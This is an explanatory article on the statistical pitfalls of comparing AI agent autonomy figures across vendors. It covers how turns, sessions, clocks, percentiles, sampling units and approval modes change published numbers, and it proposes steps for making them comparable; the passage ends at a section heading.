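# Why autonomy statistics from different AI agent products cannot be compared, and how to make them comparable

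## What an autonomy figure measures

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as running code or sending messages, in a loop to reach a goal. Companies that sell agents publish autonomy figures, which are statistics on how independently their products work, such as how long an agent runs before it stops, how often people approve or interrupt its actions, and how much of a job people hand over. Buyers use these figures to choose between products, researchers use them to track how quickly people are delegating work, and regulators use them to judge how much human oversight remains. Each company calculates its figures from its own logs, using its own definitions.

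Even the word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and compares OpenAI's current definition, which emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently, with Anthropic's, which emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Defining an agent as a model that uses tools in a loop is less demanding, and anyone with access to a log can check whether a system qualifies. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an outside analysis of coding-agent logs, uses this definition.

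### One request, five tool calls

Anthropic's developer documentation describes an agent given the instruction "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", a file of program code. The agent runs the tests and finds three failures. It reads the file and its tests, edits the file, runs the tests again, which now pass, and reports the result in one sentence. The two test runs, two file reads and one edit are each a tool call, so the job takes five tool calls.

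A turn is the agent's work between one human message and the next, so the whole job is one turn, but products define turns differently. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) uses the same definition for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a turn covers all the work that follows one user input. Anthropic's developer documentation defines a turn as one pass through the loop, so the same job counts as four turns, including one for the closing report. GitHub's *The agent loop* likewise defines a turn as a single model call in the command-line version of Copilot. Yet when Anthropic's researchers time turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, they measure from when the agent starts until it stops, so the job is one turn again. An average of "four turns per session" could therefore mean four exchanges with a person, or one instruction and no further contact.

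A session is a series of turns that the product groups together. If the person in the example then writes "now update the documentation", the agent begins a second turn in the same session. Anthropic's developer kit and Codex (where sessions are called threads) both let people resume an old session with its history intact, so one session can span several sittings.

A permission prompt is a request that a person allow one action before the agent takes it. Chen shows one from Codex in which the agent asks to run a test command. The person can allow it, allow it and skip the prompt for later commands that begin the same way, or refuse. The turn pauses until the person answers. Whether a prompt appears depends on the approval mode, the setting that decides which actions need a person's permission, which ones software checks, and which run unchecked. The rules Anthropic publishes for Claude Code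 and those in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* imply very different numbers of prompts for the auth.ts job.

| Product and mode | Treatment of the five tool calls | Permission prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | The reads run; both test runs and the edit wait for a person | 3 |
| Claude Code, accept edits | The reads and the edit run; both test runs wait for a person | 2 |
| Claude Code, auto | A second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the person's place | 0 |
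| Codex, Auto preset | All five run inside the working folder | 0 |

These counts follow from the written rules, and a real run could differ. For instance, Codex would ask for approval if the tests needed network access. The five tool calls are the same in every row, and all three Claude Code rows could use the same model, but human involvement still ranges from three approvals to none.

### Where autonomy resides

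*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "autonomy" in its ordinary sense, meaning how independently an agent acts without human intervention. Researchers disagree about how to measure it. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex class of task on which its success rate exceeds a chosen threshold. This measures capability and doesn't take the approval mode into account. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* scores the impact of the code that runs an agent and the oversight that code allows, without having to give the agent a task.

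*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a choice that developers make, and defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. To separate autonomy from capability, the paper describes five ways that an agent with the same model, tools and computer could handle one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user plans and does the research while the agent suggests search queries. At the highest, the agent writes the whole report and the user has an activity log and an emergency off-switch. At the levels in between, the user works as a collaborator, a consultant or an approver.

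An agent's design sets limits, and people behave differently within them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines that behaviour in logs of Claude Code and of the interface through which other companies use Anthropic's models. It concludes that autonomy is a property of a deployment, which the model, the user and the product shape together.

The model, the user and the product all affect an autonomy figure. The model stops to ask questions, and does so more often on more complex tasks. Users give the model more freedom as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code take every action without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The product determines which mode a session starts in. Claude Code's auto mode changes who approves actions and also nudges the model to keep working without stopping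 for clarifying questions.

Anthropic's main argument that models alone don't explain the growth in the longest turns is that the growth was smooth across several model releases, whereas a pure model effect should have produced a jump at each one. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a new model's effect would also look smooth if people adopted it gradually. The evidence on experience is also limited, because people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Most importantly for comparing figures, Anthropic acknowledges in the same study that it cannot measure these influences in isolation and that its turn durations are the net result of all of them. The same is true of any headline figure drawn from ordinary use.

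### One rate from many groups

A simple formula describes what such a net result contains:

$$R = \sum_g w_g \, r_g$$

R is the published rate. Each g is a group of use, defined by a combination of task type, user type and approval mode, such as bug fixes by experienced users in auto mode. The weight w_g is the group's share of all use, so the weights add up to 1, and r_g is the rate inside the group. Even three task types, two user types and three modes make 18 groups, so the published rate combines 18 rates and 18 weights into one percentage.

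R can change even if every r_g stays the same. For example, a hypothetical product has only two groups of users, and both groups behave exactly the same way from March to June.

| Group | Rate inside the group | Share of sessions, March | Share of sessions, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users, manual approval | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| Experienced users, auto mode | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Published rate R | | 38% | 56% |

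In March R is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38%, and in June it is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 56%. A company could announce that autonomy rose 18 points in three months, although nobody in either group worked any differently. When the group rates stay constant, the change in R is the sum of each group's change in weight times its rate. With two groups, this equals the shift in share times the gap between the rates, here 0.3 × 60 = 18 points.

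The published rate can also move in the opposite direction from every group's rate. Suppose that by September a wave of sign-ups has returned the shares to 70% and 30%, while product improvements have raised both groups' rates by five points, to 25% and 85%. R is then 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 85 = 43%, which is 13 points lower than in June, even though both groups need less help.

The formula holds for shares and averages, but not for medians, because a median is not a weighted sum of the groups' medians. A change in the mix can still move the median, or keep it steady while the groups themselves change. The median turn in Claude Code stayed near 45 seconds as the number of users grew, and Anthropic attributes this to new users continually joining, since they give the agent less latitude.

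### Products A and B

The vendors of two invented products, A and B, each publish a hands-off rate, the share of sessions with no human message or approval between the first instruction and the agent's final stop. A's rate is 62% and B's is 47%, each measured over 1,000 sessions.

Under this definition, the auth.ts job is hands-off in auto mode but not in Manual mode, where a person approves three actions. If the person asks for the documentation update in the same session, that session is no longer hands-off, because a human message now falls in the middle. If the person opens a new session for it, both sessions can be hands-off. A session also counts as hands-off if the agent stopped to ask a question and nobody replied.

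Logs can also be misleading. In Copilot's autopilot mode, when the agent stops without marking its task complete, the software inserts a synthetic "user message" to make it continue. A count that doesn't exclude these messages would treat them as human input.

The 15-point difference between A and B is unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 sessions on each side, the 95% margin is about 4 points either way if the sessions are independent, and somewhat wider in practice because sessions by the same person resemble each other. But the two percentages alone don't show whether A's agent is more autonomous than B's. A may have the better model. It may also start its users in a more permissive mode, attract more experienced people, or receive easier work, and its vendor may cut sessions shorter.

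A buyer with 1,000 sessions a month who assumes the gap reflects a real difference between the products will expect 150 more sessions to run unattended with A. But if the gap comes from the starting mode, the buyer could have got much the same result from B by changing a setting. A high hands-off rate on routine coding is also a poor guide to work in which an expert keeps the final decision. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describes many deployed agents as supporting such experts, for example nurses handling insurance authorisations.

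Lassiter and Bent warn that, without shared criteria, people evaluate quite different systems under the same name, which makes results hard to compare or reproduce. A researcher who plotted A's rate for one year and B's for the next would report a 15-point fall in autonomy that may never have happened.

Regulators can misjudge risk in either direction. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. They compare an agent that earns money unaided with one that can do so only after its user clicks to approve a step. A test that records only unaided success would flag only the first agent, though the risks are similar because the second needs just one click. Similarly, B's 47% could include many sessions in which people approved everything without reading it, so a regulator would be mistaken to take the lower rate as proof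 of closer oversight. Anthropic advises policymakers against requiring approval of every action because it says the rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and gains from fewer prompts, but its advice is consistent with the problem in B's figure, since a count of approvals does not show whether the person was in a position to step in.

Moving from two headline rates towards a reliable comparison takes eleven steps, some of which use A and B again as examples. Anyone with two published figures can start on steps 1 to 8, but steps 9 to 11 require vendors and independent testers to collect data in a new way.

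1. Write down exactly what each figure counts, whom it covers and over which dates.
2. Consider why the vendor chose to publish that figure, and which others it could have drawn from the same logs.
3. Translate the vendors' categories of delegated work into a single set.
4. Record each product's default settings and approval modes on the dates the figure covers.
5. Allow for who chose the autonomous mode, since the people who switch it on differ from those who leave it off.
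6. Recompute both rates as if the two products had the same mix of work.
7. Count what became of the work: whether people kept it, changed it, discarded it or reverted it.
8. Mark each point at which a change of product or model broke the series.
9. Record agent activity in a shared format, so that the same event counts the same way in every product.
10. Run the same test on every product.
11. Publish each figure with the definitions and settings that others need to compare it.

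## Writing down exactly what each figure counts

A published autonomy figure is usually a number and a few words, such as "45 seconds per turn". Anyone comparing it with another figure first needs to write down six facts about it, which companies often put in footnotes, chart captions or appendices.

- Event: what the company observed, such as an agent working without a pause or a person approving an action.
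- Unit: what one observation stands for, such as a tool call, a turn, a session, or one person's use on one day.
- Denominator: the full set of units behind the figure, and any that the company left out.
- Clock: for a duration, the moments at which timing starts, pauses and stops.
- Percentile: the point in the distribution that the figure describes. Half of all units lie below the median, and 999 in 1,000 lie below the 99.9th percentile.
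- Period: the dates the data covers.

If a fact is missing, write "unknown" rather than a guess.

Writers who repeat a figure can easily lose its unit. The Decoder's article *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's median turn of about 45 seconds as 45 seconds per "work step". The auth.ts job is one turn with five tool calls, so a reader who counts each tool call as a step would expect it to last almost four minutes.

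### Turn duration in Claude Code

Anthropic times each turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. It calculates percentiles over all turns in interactive use of Claude Code. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, as a seven-day rolling average, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

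Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly the same. The claim that Claude Code works alone for almost twice as long as it did in the autumn is therefore true only of the longest turns, about one in 1,000. A developer who starts 50 turns a day would see one such turn about every 20 working days.

The end date also matters. The 99.9th percentile declined somewhat after mid-January, while the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic gives the figure as about 42 minutes elsewhere in the same study, and both numbers are correct for their dates.

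Elapsed time also depends on speed. Anthropic's Fast Mode for its Opus 4.6 model generates output 2.5 times faster than the regular version, so 20 minutes of generation in a turn would take only 8, with the same work and human contact. Subagents, extra agents that the main agent starts to work alongside it, also shorten turns. Permission prompts can lengthen turns. Anthropic's list of events that stop the timer doesn't mention these prompts. If the timer keeps running during a prompt, an agent that asks to run a command while its user is at lunch for an hour will appear to have worked independently for that hour.

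### The same product in customers' telemetry

Jellyfish Research studied Claude Code from the outside, using telemetry, the usage records that a product logs automatically. Its figure at the 99.9th percentile is 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's. The agents in its data may really have run longer, but the two figures also differ in denominator, clock and period, and possibly in unit.

The chart caption labels the 94-minute figure as a session, but the study's method and its chart of changes over time use turns. In that second chart, the longest turns lasted roughly 70 to 100 minutes for most of the period, so 94 minutes is probably a figure for turns. The data comes from companies and runs to late April 2026, after Anthropic's period ended. Jellyfish Research also didn't separate sessions with a person at the keyboard from those launched by a script, because the telemetry has no direct field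 for this.

Jellyfish's clock counts "wall minutes", which include idle gaps. In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent spent over three hours waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes without producing anything. Anthropic's clock also measures elapsed time, so it would include waiting for a test too. The rule for when a turn ends may matter more. If an agent finishes in five minutes and its user returns an hour later, Anthropic's clock stops after five minutes. Jellyfish defines a turn as a stretch of consecutive active minutes, but also says that it ends just before the next minute of human activity. If that end point decides the length, the same turn lasts over an hour.

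Wall minutes equal the time from a turn's start to its end, in minutes, plus one. The published median of 1 is therefore the lowest possible value. It is consistent with Anthropic's figure of 45 seconds but doesn't confirm it, since a typical turn of 10 seconds would also give 1.

Jellyfish Research also reports that 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of length. Low supervision means that a person was active for at most 30% of the turn's time. Part of this gap arises because supervision is measured as a share of that time. Two minutes of human activity make up 67% of a three-minute turn but 2% of a 94-minute turn, so longer turns score lower even if people do the same amount.

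Two university groups provide a check on both companies. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) applied one definition to Claude Code and Codex logs from 43 developers, timing each request from the user's message to the agent's final response.

| Source | Whose use | Median | Long tail |
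|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive Claude Code users | About 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes at the 99.9th percentile |
| Jellyfish Research | Companies using Claude Code | 1 minute | 94 minutes at the 99.9th percentile |
| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source developers using Claude Code | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes at the 99.9th percentile |
| Zhu and colleagues | 43 developers using Claude Code or Codex | 38 seconds | 44 minutes at the 99th percentile |

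The last row and Anthropic's figure are both about 45 minutes, but they are different percentiles. About one request in 100 from the 43 developers lasted longer than 44 minutes, while about one turn in 1,000 in Anthropic's data lasted longer than 45, so turns of that length were roughly ten times as common among the 43 developers. The mean length of their requests was 4.3 minutes, nearly seven times the median, because a few very long requests pull the mean up. A company could truthfully publish either the mean or the median as typical.

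Two studies can count different events even when they use the same unit and study the same product. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with Claude Code asking in about 3% of turns and users interrupting in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The studies could differ because they had different users or because they had different rules for what counts as a clarifying question. To find out, someone would have to apply both sets of rules to the same sessions.

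### Sixty hours of work in one day

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the heaviest users among its own staff, those at the 99th percentile, regularly generated more than 60 hours of Codex turns a day. The definition is in the accompanying research paper. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, calculated each person's daily runtime in four steps:

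1. For each turn, add up the time between requests to the model and its responses, including tool calls.
2. Keep gaps of up to 30 minutes and remove longer ones, which often mean that the agent is paused or waiting for its user.
3. Add together all the turns a person started, even when they overlap, and leave out non-interactive turns such as those in a batch script.
4. Assign each turn's full duration to the day on which it began.

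The figure adds up the length of every turn one person runs in a day, so overlapping turns can take the total past 24 hours. The paper puts the 99th percentile at about 71 hours, or nearly three agents running around the clock. The median for OpenAI staff on June 11 was 2.5 hours.

The 80-fold ratio between OpenAI's 60 hours and Anthropic's 45 minutes is meaningless because the two figures measure different things. An employee who runs ten threads for six hours each can generate 60 hours of Codex turns in a day without any turn lasting longer than 15 minutes. OpenAI also estimates how long a person would need to do the tasks that users delegate, which is a third measure of time.

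Johnston and colleagues exclude accounts that were inactive on the day. This makes little difference at OpenAI, where nearly everyone uses Codex, but a large difference elsewhere. Among people with individual accounts who used ChatGPT or Codex in a 28-day period, fewer than 1% used Codex. If the percentiles were calculated over all of those people, the 99th percentile of daily Codex runtime would be zero.

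The 30-minute rule can also give a longer run a shorter runtime. An agent that works for 10 minutes, waits 29 minutes for a test and works for another 10 has a runtime of 49 minutes. If the wait lasts 31 minutes, the runtime falls to 20.

Written out in full, the three companies' figures have little in common.

| | Anthropic | Jellyfish Research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Claude Code working until it stops | Claude Code activity between human inputs | Codex turns running |
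| Unit | Turn | Probably a turn | One person's day |
| Denominator | All interactive turns | Turns at companies that share telemetry | OpenAI staff active that day |
| Clock | Elapsed time from start to stop | Elapsed time, including idle gaps | Sum over turns, without gaps longer than 30 minutes |
| Percentile | 99.9th | 99.9th | 99th |
| Period | September 2025 to January 2026 | Spring 2026 | June 2026 |
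| Result | Over 45 minutes | 94 minutes | Over 60 hours |

### One run, several lengths

Differences in clocks are easiest to see on a single run. Suppose a person gives an agent one instruction and answers each permission prompt immediately, and the agent works for 40 minutes before reporting back.

| Minutes | Main agent | Subagents | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Works | Three work for 10 minutes each | Approves actions at minutes 4 and 9 |
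| 10 to 30 | Waits for a test server | None | Does nothing |
| 30 to 40 | Works | None | Approves an action at minute 32 |

The elapsed time is 40 minutes. Active time, during which at least one agent was working, is 10 + 10 = 20 minutes. Working time summed over all agents is 50 minutes, 20 for the main agent and 30 for the three subagents. The longest stretch without a human act is 23 minutes, from the approval at minute 9 to the one at minute 32.

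All four figures are reasonable measures of how long the agent worked, but each depends on different things. A faster test server would shorten the elapsed time and the longest stretch but not the active time. Starting the run in a mode without permission prompts would raise the longest stretch from 23 to 40 minutes and leave the other three figures unchanged.

The published rules give different results for this run as well. Anthropic's clock gives 40 minutes if a permission prompt doesn't stop it. OpenAI's rule includes the 20-minute wait because the wait is shorter than 30 minutes. The rule gives 40 minutes if the subagents' work falls inside the main turn, or 70 if each subagent counts as a separate turn. Under Jellyfish's definition, the result depends on whether an approval counts as human activity. If it does, the run splits into four turns, none longer than about 23 minutes.

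A count of human acts also needs a precise definition, because software sometimes writes messages in the user's place, as with Copilot's synthetic "user messages". *TraceDance* (2026) measured how common this is in two other agents. Claude Code sessions averaged 7.8 inputs, of which users wrote 5.8. Sessions in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, averaged 10.7 inputs, of which users wrote 3.3. The rest were automatic messages such as reminders and scheduled check-ins. Counting every input would make people seem more involved in OpenClaw sessions, but counting only what people wrote makes them seem more involved in Claude Code sessions.

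When a user sends a message while the agent is still working, the software delivers the message with the next tool result. Zhu and colleagues therefore count the agent's next step as started by a tool, so a tally of user-started steps misses people who steer the agent this way.

### What sampling by tool call does

Many figures are shares, such as the percentage of actions that involve a person, and these depend on how the company draws its sample. Anthropic sampled 998,481 individual tool calls from its public API, the interface through which other companies use its models. Claude read each call in context and estimated whether a person was involved. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

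Long runs make more tool calls than short ones, so each tends to contribute more calls to a random sample. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median session had 25 tool calls and a session at the 99th percentile had 1,438. The longer session is about 58 times as likely to supply any given call in the sample. Anthropic acknowledges that its method over-represents work such as software engineering, where an agent edits files repeatedly. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, but that doesn't mean it accounts for half of the agents companies have built.

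A hypothetical product with 100 users illustrates the size of this effect. Ninety are occasional users with two sessions each, and 10% of those sessions are hands-off. The other ten are heavy users with 50 sessions each, and 60% of those are hands-off. Each session contains 10 tool calls for occasional users and 60 for heavy users. A hands-off session has one turn by definition, and every other session has four. In total, 318 of the 680 sessions are hands-off.

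| Sample drawn by | Calculation | Hands-off share |
|---|---|---|
| User | 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% | 15% |
| Turn | 318 ÷ (318 + 362 × 4) | 18% |
| Session | 318 ÷ 680 | 47% |
| Tool call | 18,180 ÷ 31,800 | 57% |

All four percentages describe the same 680 sessions. Sampling by user gives an occasional user as much weight as a heavy one. Sampling by turn favours sessions with many turns, and sampling by tool call favours long runs by heavy users. A buyer who wants to know what a typical employee will experience needs the per-user figure, while someone estimating how many actions an agent takes without supervision needs the per-tool-call figure.

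Anthropic calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound because, when it checked Claude's classifications by hand, it found that Claude sometimes classified a person as involved when none was, for instance when the agent was only moderating or analysing a message that a person had written. Claude's classifications of no involvement were nearly always correct. If one in ten of the positive classifications were wrong, the true share would be about 66% instead of the estimated 73%.

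These errors could also distort the comparison between simple and complex tasks. In a made-up example, if Claude's positive judgements were wrong 20% of the time on simple tasks and 5% of the time on complex ones, the gap would shrink from 20 points to about 6. If the error rates were reversed, it would grow to about 29. The gap's direction is plausible, since it is harder to approve every step of a long task, but its size is less certain.

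The 73% upper bound applies only to human involvement visible in the context of a tool call. Anthropic notes that a customer may have people review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it, so the share of actions that someone eventually checks could be higher. The share of work with a human in the loop also depends on whether tool calls or runs are sampled. If people supervise long runs less closely, the share will be higher for runs than for tool calls.

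### Which conversions are possible

Once both figures have six entries, arithmetic can remove some of the differences between them, and it works well for means. In the logs from Zhu and colleagues, the average request took 4.3 minutes and the average session had 9.2 requests, so the average session had 39.6 minutes of agent work. The study's separate averages for model generation and tool use, 16.1 and 23.5 minutes, add up to the same number. Multiplying two averages like this only works if they cover the same users and dates.

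Multiplying the median request time by the median number of requests per session doesn't give the median session time. The median request took 38 seconds and the median session had one request, which would suggest a median session of 38 seconds, but model generation alone took 2 minutes in the median session.

The elapsed time and the number of approvals give only a range for the longest stretch without an approval. In the 40-minute run, three approvals divide the time into four stretches, so the longest lasted between 10 and 40 minutes. Finding its actual length, 23 minutes, requires the time of each approval.

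| To convert | Into | You need |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per turn | Mean time per session | Mean turns per session |
| Agent-hours per person per day | Average number of agents running at once | Division by 24 |
| Elapsed time | Active time | The time of every event in the log |
| All inputs | Human messages | A record of who or what wrote each input |
| A percentile of turns | A percentile of users | Every turn's duration and its user |
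| Share of tool calls | Share of sessions | The number of calls in each sampled call's session |

The last conversion uses a simple correction. If a session has 60 tool calls, each of its calls should count for one-sixtieth:

$$\text{share of sessions} = \frac{\sum_i y_i / n_i}{\sum_i 1 / n_i}$$

Here y_i is 1 if sampled call i comes from a hands-off session and 0 if it doesn't, and n_i is the number of calls in the session containing call i. In the invented product, 57% of tool calls come from hands-off sessions, and the correction converts this to the share of sessions that are hands-off, 47%. Anthropic cannot apply the correction to its API figures because it has no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions.

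The rule for counting idle time can change a figure greatly, and applying a different rule requires the raw logs. Zhu and colleagues found that waiting for people took up 92% of total session time, because some users leave sessions open for days. When they capped each wait at one hour, the share fell to 64% and the average session shrank from 8.2 hours to 1.8.

Buyers can make some of these conversions themselves, since Claude Code and Codex both log every session by default. SyFI, the University of Washington group behind the same logs, publishes a timing rule that works for both products. The clock starts at the user's message and stops at the agent's last output before the next request, so it includes waits for tools and excludes the time a person takes to reply. This rule gives 40 minutes for the invented run.

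Even raw logs don't always show how time was spent. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues compared the total time of each tool call with the time the tool was running. The tool wasn't running for about 19% of the total, which may include time spent waiting for a person's approval. They couldn't make the same comparison for Claude Code because its logs lack comparable timings.

When a product's logs belong to the vendor, an outsider can ask the vendor to do the counting. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups chose the questions and received only aggregated results. One of them, the non-profit evaluator METR, received results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. Researchers could also request counts that software computes directly, such as the number of human messages in each conversation.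 If that count left out automatic messages, the share of conversations with exactly one human message would be an upper limit on the hands-off rate. The true rate would be lower if people approved actions along the way in some of those conversations.

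## Reading figures that vendors chose to publish

A company that logs every action its agent takes can calculate hundreds of true statistics, but it publishes only a few. The next step is to ask why the vendor chose a particular figure and what other figures the same logs would have produced. For Codex, Johnston and colleagues partly answer this by often reporting two figures for the same behaviour.

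| Behaviour | A figure that suggests heavy use | A figure that suggests light use |
|---|---|---|
| Running several agents at once | Over 10% of users run three or more at some point each week | 63.9% of individual users never ran two at once during a week in June 2026 |
| Daily agent runtime per person at OpenAI | About 71 hours at the 99th percentile | 2.5 hours at the median |
| Codex's share of the text that engineers at customer organisations generate with ChatGPT and Codex | 88.3% of all the text | 26.8% for the average engineer |

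All six figures are correct. The two in the last row differ so much because many engineers don't use Codex at all, and its users generate far more text than other engineers.

### The longest run in a product launch

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, published in September 2025, says the company has observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours" on complex tasks. Two months later, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* said that the model had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says only that this 2026 model can run ambiguous engineering work "for days".

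None of these pages gives the number of long runs the company started or the number that ended with usable work. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a 30-hour run is routine or happened once in a thousand attempts. If each attempt has probability p of producing such a run, the chance of seeing at least one in n attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose that p is 1 in 1,000. A company that makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of getting a 30-hour run to announce, while a company that makes 5,000 attempts with the same model has a 99% chance. Anthropic's 30-hour run therefore doesn't show that its model was more independent than the one that ran for 24 hours.

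News coverage can turn one observation into a general ability, as in the Axios headline *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the model spent the 30 hours building one software application with "minimal oversight", so the run may not have been fully autonomous. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI hadn't shared details of the workloads behind its own claim.

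Customers' records have the same gap. TechSpot reports that Ramp, an early customer for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model, ran it for 38 hours on a machine-learning task, during which the model launched six experiments and revised an earlier conclusion. This account gives more detail about the work than the companies' own claims do, but it still covers only one run, which a customer chose to describe.

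Earlier models failed on long jobs when they ran out of context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. OpenAI trained GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max to compress its own history and carry on, and a single record run is enough to show that this can work. OpenAI tells developers to review the agent's work before they deploy it.

To judge how often long runs succeed, a reader needs to know how many were attempted. Both companies can publish figures with a known denominator. OpenAI's launch page, for example, gives a score of 77.9% on 500 benchmark problems. More recently, OpenAI has also published success rates for long tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the company's claim that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. That figure is less striking than a 30-hour run but more useful,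 because a buyer can infer that about half of such tasks would need help or fail.

### The far end of a distribution

A high percentile is more informative than a record because it has a denominator, but it still describes few people. The text of OpenAI's announcement gives the 60-hour figure for its heaviest users but no median.

The employees with the highest runtimes may also change from day to day. The runtime figure is daily, so it doesn't show whether the same few employees run several agents around the clock or many employees each have an occasional very busy day. A manager planning for staff who supervise agents full time would need to know which.

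Growth in the top percentiles can also mislead. Runtime at the 99th percentile within OpenAI rose by nearly 88% from April 7, 2026, which implies a gain of about 33 hours, from 38 to 71. A median that grew at the same rate would have gained little more than an hour. The researchers found that lower percentiles grew by a larger percentage, so a chart in hours makes the change look more confined to heavy users than it was.

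Extreme percentiles are useful for spotting where use may be heading. Johnston and colleagues present OpenAI's staff as an example of what happens when access is cheap and training is common, and say the company isn't a typical organisation. Anyone using the figure for another purpose should convert the percentile into a number of people and find the median for the same dates.

### Users who did something at least once

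OpenAI reports that, in May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users made at least one Codex request that would take a person more than 30 minutes. The share was 70.2% for requests that would take a person more than an hour and 25.6% for those that would take more than eight hours.

1. They drew a random 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train models on their data. This leaves out company accounts and anyone who had opted out, perhaps because their work was confidential.
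2. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, read the conversations and estimated how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need without AI. Its instructions excluded waiting, approvals and the agent's own runtime.
3. For each threshold, they counted the users with at least one request above it in the month.

To check the model's judgement, Johnston and colleagues had it estimate times for 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. They were generally longer than those times, which the researchers attribute partly to the speed of competitive programmers. The model can evidently tell simple problems from complicated ones, but self-contained puzzles are a poor test of whether it can distinguish a six-hour project from a nine-hour one. OpenAI says in a footnote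 that the thresholds are "directional rather than exact".

The figures also describe what people asked Codex to do, regardless of what it delivered. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* includes OpenAI's caveats about the sample and the estimates, but describes the 70.2% as users whose request would "save" more than an hour. Someone who asks for a day's work and discards the result still counts towards the 25.6%, even though they saved no time.

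Even if the estimates are perfect, the share of users who did something at least once depends on how often they use the product. The formula for record runs applies here too, with n as the number of requests a user makes. Suppose that each request, whoever makes it, has a 1% chance of needing more than eight hours of human work.

| Requests per user in the month | Users with at least one eight-hour request |
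|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 100 | 63% |

The typical request is the same size in every row. OpenAI's 25.6% would fit a product whose users make 29 requests a month, 1% of them large, or one whose users make three a month, 9% of them large. People delegate far more of their work in the second product.

Large requests probably cluster among certain users, which lowers the share of users who make at least one. If only a tenth of users ever make them, that share can't exceed 10%, however many requests everyone sends.

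Heavy users are also more likely to be counted by mistake, since one wrong rating from the judge is enough to move a user over the threshold. If gpt-5-mini wrongly rated one request in 200 as needing more than eight hours, 14% of users with 30 requests would cross the threshold in error.

Readers can't fully remove the effect of frequency using the paper's data. They would need the number of requests per user, or the share of all requests above each threshold, for every month. The paper does chart the share of turns above the thresholds by position in a conversation, and the first turn is more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour. But the chart covers only May 2026, and the paper doesn't give the number of turns at each position, so readers can't calculate an overall share or a trend from it.

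The paper gives shares for two thresholds in both December 2025 and May 2026, which allows a partial correction. If large requests fall at random among similar users, the share of users with at least one is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the average number of large requests per user, so m = −ln(1 − share).

| Human time needed | Share of users, December | Share of users, May | Implied requests per user, December | Implied requests per user, May | Growth |
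|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 hour | 35.4% | 70.2% | 0.44 | 1.21 | 2.8 times |
| At least 8 hours | 2.1% | 25.6% | 0.021 | 0.30 | 14 times |

If people had sent more requests of the same sizes, both rows would have grown by the same factor. Instead, the eight-hour requests grew five times as much, and their share of all requests over an hour rose from about 5% to about 24%. This supports OpenAI's claim that people are delegating larger tasks, though the size of the shift is uncertain because users differ and many were new. The calculation can't show how much of the 2.8-fold rise came from more frequent use.

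A longer period also makes a user more likely to be counted. A user who makes ten requests a week, 1% of them large, has a 9.6% chance of making at least one large request in a week and a 33% chance in four weeks. The threshold for counting can also be low. In the figure for running several agents at once, two agents count as simultaneous if they overlap for more than 30 seconds.

Johnston and colleagues explain in an appendix that shares of this kind, which they also calculate for task categories, measure breadth rather than intensity. They are therefore suitable for estimating how many people have tried something. To learn how people usually work, readers need the share of requests and the typical number of requests per user.

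### Units that a company invents

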